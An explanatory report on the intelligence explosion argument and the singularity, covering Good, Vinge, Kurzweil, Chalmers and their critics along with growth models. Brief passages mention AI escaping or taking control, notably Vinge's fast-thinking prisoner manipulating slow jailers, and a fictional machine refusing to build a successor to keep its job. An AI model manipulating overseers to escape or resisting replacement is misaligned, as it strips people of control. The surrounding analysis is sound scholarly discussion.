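# The Technological Singularity: The Intelligence Explosion Argument and Whether Superintelligence Would Seem Magical

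## What do "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or so deep that earlier ways of forecasting fail. Writers differ on what would define it, but most expect the cause to be a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. Many expect that system to come out of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. This process may speed up, hold steady or die out, and much of the dispute over the singularity is about which to expect.

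The idea started among mathematicians in the 1950s and circulated in science fiction and futurism for decades before business took it up. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, November 2026) described Silicon Valley leaders who think the turning point has already come and that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. About two weeks later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders points out, so nobody can settle which view is right.

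### Where the words come from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir published a year after von Neumann's death. They discussed how technology was advancing faster and faster, as if towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote these words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's summary of the conversation, and they don't mention thinking machines. In the sentence just before them, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that future generations might lose interest in science.

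Both men would have known the mathematical sense of the word. A singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. For example, the quantity 1/(10 − t), with t in years, equals 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and has no value at year ten. Ordinary exponential growth never does this. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and is still finite at every later date.

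According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and in 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good described a runaway improvement in machines. Good named this process an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that met this demanding definition would also surpass people at designing machines, so he concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would work on.

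Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined the two ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, but he considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He argued that natural selection solves problems by trying out solutions on living creatures, while humans can run the trials in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran them much faster still would be roughly as far ahead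 of humans as humans are of other animals. He thought writers of realistic science fiction had already met the consequence as an opaque wall across the future, beyond which they could not extrapolate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his case for a singularity on trends in technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds itself up, because people use the methods of one stage to build the next, and because a technology that becomes cheaper attracts more money for its own improvement. He expected that when one method reached its limits, as he thought shrinking transistors would by 2019, another would replace it. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had itself shrunk, from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to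 one year by the time he wrote.

From such trends, Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A century has ten doublings, and if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Computer speeds can be measured, but his law depends on the overall rate of progress, which is much less certain because it depends on which inventions a historian chooses to count. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would only look infinite to people with present-day minds, so his singularity is not a mathematical one.

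### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" referred to several theories. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and dangers of AI, sorted them into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

*Accelerating change*, Kurzweil's school, holds that people expect about as much change in the future as in the past, while technological change is speeding up. Its strong claim adds that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. *Event horizon*, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that minds smarter than human will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. *Intelligence explosion*,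 the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off more than one further improvement of similar size, until it produces superintelligence.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Human engineers might keep technological progress accelerating smoothly for a century without ever building a machine more intelligent than themselves. A laboratory might build a single machine that outthinks everyone, even if neither the machine nor its makers could build a better one. That machine's behaviour could be unpredictable without a self-improvement loop or a trend of accelerating progress. A self-improvement loop might also begin after fifty years without acceleration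 and rapidly increase machine intelligence in a fairly predictable direction, just as a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, contradicts the claim that nothing after that arrival is predictable. It also contradicts the claim that progress will then run at machine speed and outpace the old trend.

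Vinge and Kurzweil do not each fit neatly into one school. Vinge took his dates from the trend in computer hardware, and he expected superhuman minds to create still better ones on ever shorter time scales, so his essay contains ideas from all three schools. Kurzweil rejected the strong event-horizon claim and thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity. But he also described a loop of self-improvement, in which a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, begin by making themselves smarter. Once they are a million times smarter and faster, he wrote, an hour brings a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the gain in speed accounts for the whole century without any contribution from the gain in intelligence.

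### Speed, numbers and quality

That gap in Kurzweil's arithmetic raises the question of what "smarter" means. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

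Vinge had already illustrated speed with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner, who has ample time to work out "helpful advice" that would also open the door. On numbers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems reach expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Quality is the hardest to picture. Vinge argued that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would probably never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life, but that it might if it were rewired first.

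Vinge called the fast mind "weakly" superhuman and the rewired one "strongly" superhuman, and he complained that most speculation dealt only with the weak kind. His complaint still applies, because quality is hard to put into an equation, unlike speed and the number of minds. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the means to reach the other two.

### What counts as an explosion

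Current researchers do not agree on what "intelligence explosion" means either, and their definitions differ enough that the same scenario could count as one under one definition but not another. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, used the term for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. That same month, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reserved it for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a singularity in the mathematical sense. The paper uses a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computer chips.

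Suppose AI research ran ten times faster for two years and then levelled off. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion, because twenty years of advances would happen in two, but Cunningham and colleagues would not. The philosopher Ord (2026) showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. Such growth would count as self-sustaining acceleration and would eventually compress years of progress into months, but it would never reach a singularity.

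Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use such equations typically think that growth will reach some limit first, and that the equation describes only the steep rise before it. The infinite sense therefore applies only to models. From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" in the compressed-years sense, which describes something that could happen in the world. This sense is vague, because "dramatic" is a matter of degree and two observers could disagree about whether an explosion was under way.

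*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about a feedback loop where AI does most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Fifty-three percent of respondents thought such an explosion was at least as likely as not. But the question was about technology as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many respondents would expect an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which depends on the progress of AI alone.

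Intelligence explosions also differ in what the AI improves. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three kinds. A software explosion needs AI to improve only software. The second kind also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs it to speed up chip production as well. The software kind gets most of the attention because its feedback loop is the fastest. A developer can use an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

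### How the dated forecasts fared

Several of these writers predicted dates. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising AI in thirty years for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. No machine of the kind he described existed by 2023, but 2030 is still four years away, and his range no longer looks foolish. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and sometimes beat human experts at AI research, although OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

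Kurzweil gave two dates, the first of which is 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges could not tell its conversation from a person's. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the terms. He has also made a much stronger prediction, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

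Kurzweil dates the singularity itself to 2045, mainly on the basis of a hardware calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his 2005 book. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on it. A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The weak step is treating that as the threshold for the singularity. On the same figures, each year's new hardware would already match all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds no clear reason why the singularity should wait for a factor of a billion. The calculation also leaves open whether the software will be ready in time.

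Kurzweil still stood by both dates in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report, though he now predicts a million-fold gain from merging with AI, where he used to predict a billion-fold one. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin, who reviewed the book when it came out, jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke fits the enthusiasts Vinge had in mind better than it fits Kurzweil, whose predicted singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now.

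### Two claims in one word

In his December podcast, Altman spoke of models improving too fast for human intuition to follow. He also spoke of inventions that people had thought impossible, among them nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. The term "singularity" encourages people to combine two separate claims. The first is that an intelligence explosion can happen. The second is that the resulting intelligence would have abilities that seem magical, meaning that observers cannot foresee how it would achieve a result, or cannot explain how it did so even when they see the result.

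An intelligence explosion could happen without producing AI that seems magical, or the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility of an explosion in which AI systems rapidly get better at the narrow work of improving AI but gain little at the broader tasks that matter to the economy, so the result wouldn't seem magical. Machines that improved at a steady pace for a century, on the other hand, might do things in 2126 that no one alive today could explain. Judging whether an explosion can happen also takes different evidence from judging whether its product would seem magical. The first depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next and how soon chips, data or slow experiments limit progress, which researchers can at least try to measure. For the second, we would need to know how much people can understand, how easily they can be persuaded, and what the laws of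 physics permit.

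## Why might machines that design better machines set off an explosion?

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is two sentences long, and he thought highly intelligent people were overlooking it. B. V. Bowden, for instance, had told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that "at double the cost" they could build an ultraintelligent one, which would go on to design others.

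Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence would rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

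Premise 1 is Good's definition, premise 2 is plainly true, and step 3 follows from them. The first problem is at step 4. If people built the first machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can build something better than itself. But that establishes only one improvement. For improvement to continue, each new machine must also be better at design than its maker, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. Good therefore needs an unstated premise that each gain in intelligence brings at least a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence.

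Whether an explosion follows depends on how the size of the gains changes from one machine to the next. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and every later machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began the series. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine still builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote that sentence as a mistake, because in their models an explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

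### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument in formal steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

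1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion nearly trivial.

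Line 4 follows logically from the other three, which are claims about the world that he defends separately. For line 1, he argues that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Even so, he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

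Whether line 2 is true depends on how people make the first AI. Sexual reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so line 2 seems more likely to be true now than when Chalmers wrote it.

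Line 3 describes the explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀", and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He then defines a sequence in which each machine creates the next and each exceeds its creator by at least δ. If δ is a ratio, such as 1.1, and every machine in the sequence has a successor, then by mathematical induction enough steps will reach any multiple of human intelligence. Induction cannot show that the successors will exist, so Chalmers states the premise missing from Good's argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

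Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one family of designs that people can start, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If a hundredfold gain were enough, the 10% series above would need 49 generations. His argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works with any ability that machines can use to build machines with more of it, such as skill at programming, as long as large enough gains in that ability bring gains in some other ability that people care about.

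A harder problem for Chalmers is how to measure intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some test. The gains are proportionate, since each machine scores ten times as high as the last. But if the same machines are scored by the base-10 logarithms of those results, they get 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers answers that a measure must fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence closely enough for the conclusion to matter, but intuition is a poor guide to how many times more intelligent one machine is than another.

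The induction also doesn't specify how long a generation takes, which could be a day or a century. To get from "eventually" to "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a separate argument about speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings long before speeds became infinite. The designers could still become enormously fast without becoming any cleverer, so Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent.

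### The obstacles he allowed

Chalmers grouped the ways his argument could fail into three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles would break the loop. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. Correlation obstacles would let the loop continue but limit its importance, for example if machines became ever better at programming without becoming better at science or diplomacy. Manifestation obstacles, such as a disaster, a shortage of energy or money, or a lack of will, would leave the ability to build better machines unused.

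Chalmers considered shrinking gains perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought the process was most likely to stop because the machines lacked the will to continue it. Good had come across a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers noted that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create greater ones might be enough, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise hold it back.

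He offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis itself. As his main example, he suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important.

Two years later, Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* answered 26 commentaries on his paper. About seven rejected the singularity outright, but none concentrated on the proportionality thesis. This disappointed Chalmers, who thought the argument's success might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition of the sequence rules out ever-smaller improvements. His logic is right, but someone still has to show that such a sequence can exist.

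A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the reasoning with the example of a superteacher, who surpasses all existing teachers at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but few people expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that the limits of pupils' brains would make the gains shrink, and that it is far from clear that anyone could train a superteacher in the first place. If machine design is different, the difference must come from facts about machines.

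### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the attack that Chalmers had hoped for. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to leave people far behind.

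He finds two faults in the Turing example. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success shows little about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

Thorstad then gives five reasons for doubt. One concerns the burden of proof: sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, and fast growth often stops. A famous model from 1960 extended the accelerating growth of world population and had it reaching infinity by 2026. The other four concern the process of improvement:

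- **Ideas run out.** Research resembles fishing in a pond where the slow fish near the surface go first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one.
- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
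- **Physical limits.** The best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and they overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
- **Weak returns on computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

He uses the same evidence against Bostrom, who had argued in *Superintelligence* that the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. Bostrom pointed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and assumed that roughly constant effort had produced it, which would mean that progress had become easier as the technology improved. But the research needed to sustain that doubling grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so progress had become much harder.

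Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, so the measurement problem in Chalmers's argument also applies to his critic's. Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One now exists, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes half the time. However, being able to complete long tasks is not the same thing as intelligence.

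Even if bottlenecks ended a tenfold speed-up after a few years, it would still be an intelligence explosion in the compressed-years sense. Thorstad is arguing against the stronger claim that machines will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He also suggests that programmers may already be close to the best possible algorithms, but they evidently weren't in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that between then and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

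Thorstad's evidence on research is harder to dismiss. The best reply accepts it but adds that progress depends on how many researchers there are, as well as on how hard ideas are to find. In pharmaceuticals and agriculture the researchers were human, and a new drug did not produce more of them. A better AI system can do research, and its owner can run many copies. Thorstad allows for this in a footnote, explaining that his claim is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research machines might supply.

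That footnote allows for an explosion. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, existing progress makes the next discovery harder or easier to find, and it also makes AI systems more capable, so that they contribute more to the search. Acceleration depends on the sum of these two effects. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect alone has been too weak to sustain acceleration, as Thorstad would predict, but a strong enough second effect could compensate. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a good reason to reject the word "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that the gains must die out.

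### One mind against a civilisation

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning tool Keras, argued that intelligence always depends on its setting and that improvement comes more from civilisation than from any single mind. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

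Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. The theorem is true, but worlds of pure noise have the same weight in that average as worlds with patterns, like ours.

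Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance works very well for a coin with that bias. Another program follows a rule due to Laplace: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. This program is more general because it can learn the bias of any coin, but if a coin alternated between heads and tails, it would miss the pattern, which a person would soon notice. Methods can thus be more or less general even if none is universal. Chollet supported his view by pointing out that the AI systems of 2017 were good only at narrow tasks such as playing Go or sorting images. That is no longer true, because a single model now writes programs, translates and solves mathematical problems.

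He also argued that a brain needs a body, an upbringing and a culture before it becomes intelligent. Several of Chalmers's commentators had made similar points, and Chalmers replied that engineers could supply these things too, by giving an AI a robotic body or surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Yudkowsky adds that even if an AI needs some experience, it may not need much, and might learn in three days what takes a person thirty years.

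The essay's argument about civilisation is the stronger objection, because it exposes a gap in Good's step 3. Good compares the machine with "any man", but no man designs an AI system alone. Thousands of people do it, using libraries, software and chip factories that millions of others built. A machine could surpass every individual designer and still be a worse designer than all of them together. Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI could not build an AI superior to itself, just as no single human could.

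Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. He also mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online. These cases refute any general rule that one mind cannot outdo the combined efforts of many, but they do not show that designing AI is like playing Go. A Go program can play against itself as often as it likes and always learns who won, while AI researchers have to train and test each new design, which takes time and expensive chips.

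A stronger reply to Chollet is to accept his point about civilisation and argue that machines could form one. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which would be closer to a scientific community than to a single genius. Those researchers would start with the same libraries and software that people use. Chollet might fall back on his claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, so more of them would help little. Yudkowsky finds this claim startling. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only today's computers for their experiments, progress would speed up about fifty-fold. Even a tenth of that speedup would fit five years of progress into one.

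Chollet also argues from history that civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, yet its problem-solving ability has grown only linearly. He says physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly agrees about recent science and blames human bureaucracy. That is a large concession, because science is probably the closest thing in history to a self-improving AI. Machines might avoid the problem if bureaucracy is the cause, but if ideas are running out, they will face the same shortage. An explosion would then depend on whether their numbers and abilities grow fast enough to make up for it.

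### One project or the whole economy

An intelligence explosion might happen inside one organisation or across the world. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" stands for the sound of something suddenly taking off. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights could build a program that improved itself until it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, because each would depend on others' tools and knowledge, and improvements would spread through the economy.

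Hanson was still defending this view fifteen years later. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he observed that technology rarely advances in very large jumps, that few technologies improve abilities across the board, and that single projects rarely keep powerful technologies secret for long. A runaway project would seem to need all three exceptions, a combination that would be extremely rare if they were independent. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself might well improve many abilities at once, and quickly.

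Progress in AI since 2008 has tested some of Yudkowsky and Hanson's side disagreements, and Yudkowsky did better on what an AI system would look like. Hanson expected intelligence to need many specialised parts, but general learning methods have turned out to cover an enormous range of tasks. Hanson also thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, while Yudkowsky called most of it "bogus". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post that scores their predictions, judges Yudkowsky obviously right about Cyc, since modern language models far surpass it and were built without drawing on it.

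Hanson did better on what it would take to build one. He stressed computing power and accumulated content, and today's leading systems come from large companies that spend vast sums on chips and data and sell access to the public. No small team has built a comparable system in a basement with the computers of 2008. The scores are open to dispute because both men argued in broad terms. One reader thought the post misread Hanson and that his model seemed to imply deep learning could not work at all.

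Their main disagreement is still open because it concerns what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and today people still direct most of that work. A company that reached this point first might keep its best system for its own research and pull further ahead each month. Or competitors might copy its methods, hire its staff and catch up. The size of the companies doesn't settle the matter, since a company with thousands of employees could leap ahead just as Yudkowsky's small team was supposed to. Good's argument doesn't settle it either, because it would be just as sound or unsound if every country had the same machines.

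### What reasoning settles and what needs measuring

Good and Chalmers establish by reasoning alone that if people can start a line of machines in which each builds a successor better by at least a fixed ratio, and nothing interrupts the line, it will pass any level of intelligence that physics allows. No experiment could overturn this. But reasoning can't show that the "if" is true, because a series in which each gain is half the one before is just as logical, and it levels off.

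To choose between them, researchers have to measure how much a more capable AI system helps find the next improvement, how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find, and how much a shortage of chips or experiments limits a large supply of machine researchers. They also need to know how long each generation takes, and whether machines that get better at designing AI also get better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in AI capabilities, on an index that combines many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They put the recent figure at about 9% and rising. They would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from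 AI.

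## When does self-improvement speed up without limit, and when does it fizzle out?

Bostrom models the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). If effort doubles and difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. If both double, the rate doesn't change.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve an AI system. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system itself supplies most of that effort, so that each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next. Most products never come near this point. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of Google, whose search engine contributes only slightly to its own improvement. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours on web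 searches and a new version makes searching 10% faster, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. He expected the effort put into improving the system to rise steeply once the system was doing most of that work itself. He also expected further improvement to stay easy or get easier, partly because a human-level system could quickly read the whole internet and run on more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would already have used these easy gains to reach human level. The objection is stronger now, since developers train their systems on much of the internet and spend billions on chips.

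How fast the system would improve depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as it becomes more capable. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance holds by definition, so it cannot show this speed.

### One exponent, three kinds of growth

The usual way to describe those changes is with a single equation. Let A be the AI's capability or efficiency, and suppose that

rate of improvement = k × A^p

where A^p means A to the power p. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p combines both halves of Bostrom's ratio: it is higher if a better system adds a lot to the effort, and lower if improvements quickly get harder to find.

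When A doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^p, but the next doubling also has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before it, which leaves three cases:

- **p below 1.** Each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 0.5, it takes about 1.41 times as long. A keeps rising for ever, but its percentage growth sinks towards zero, which Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out".
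- **p equal to 1.** Every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- **p above 1.** Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last. If p is 1.5, the fraction is about 0.71. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so A has a mathematical singularity.

The boundary at p = 1 is sharp, but when p is only slightly above it, the singularity can take a long time to arrive. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) calculated the arrival time when A starts at 1 and k is 1. The singularity comes after one unit of time if p is 2, ten if p is 1.1, and a hundred if p is 1.01.

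World population once seemed to follow a curve of this kind. In the 1960 model that Thorstad mentions, published by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot in *Doomsday*, population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted the model to 24 population estimates spanning nearly two thousand years, and the best-fitting growth exponent was about 2. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite, and the date passed with about eight billion people alive.

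In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) writes that population stopped fitting the curve in 1970, while Willms found it still above the curve in 1994. Both can be right, because a population above the curve can take years to fall below it after growth slows. One revision that Sandberg describes keeps growth proportional to the square of the population but accounts for the limits of human reproduction, so the population no longer reaches infinity. A close fit to two millennia of data did not show that the loop would continue.

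### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The exponent p combines several effects. To separate them, many recent papers start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage growth rate that the same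 researchers can achieve.

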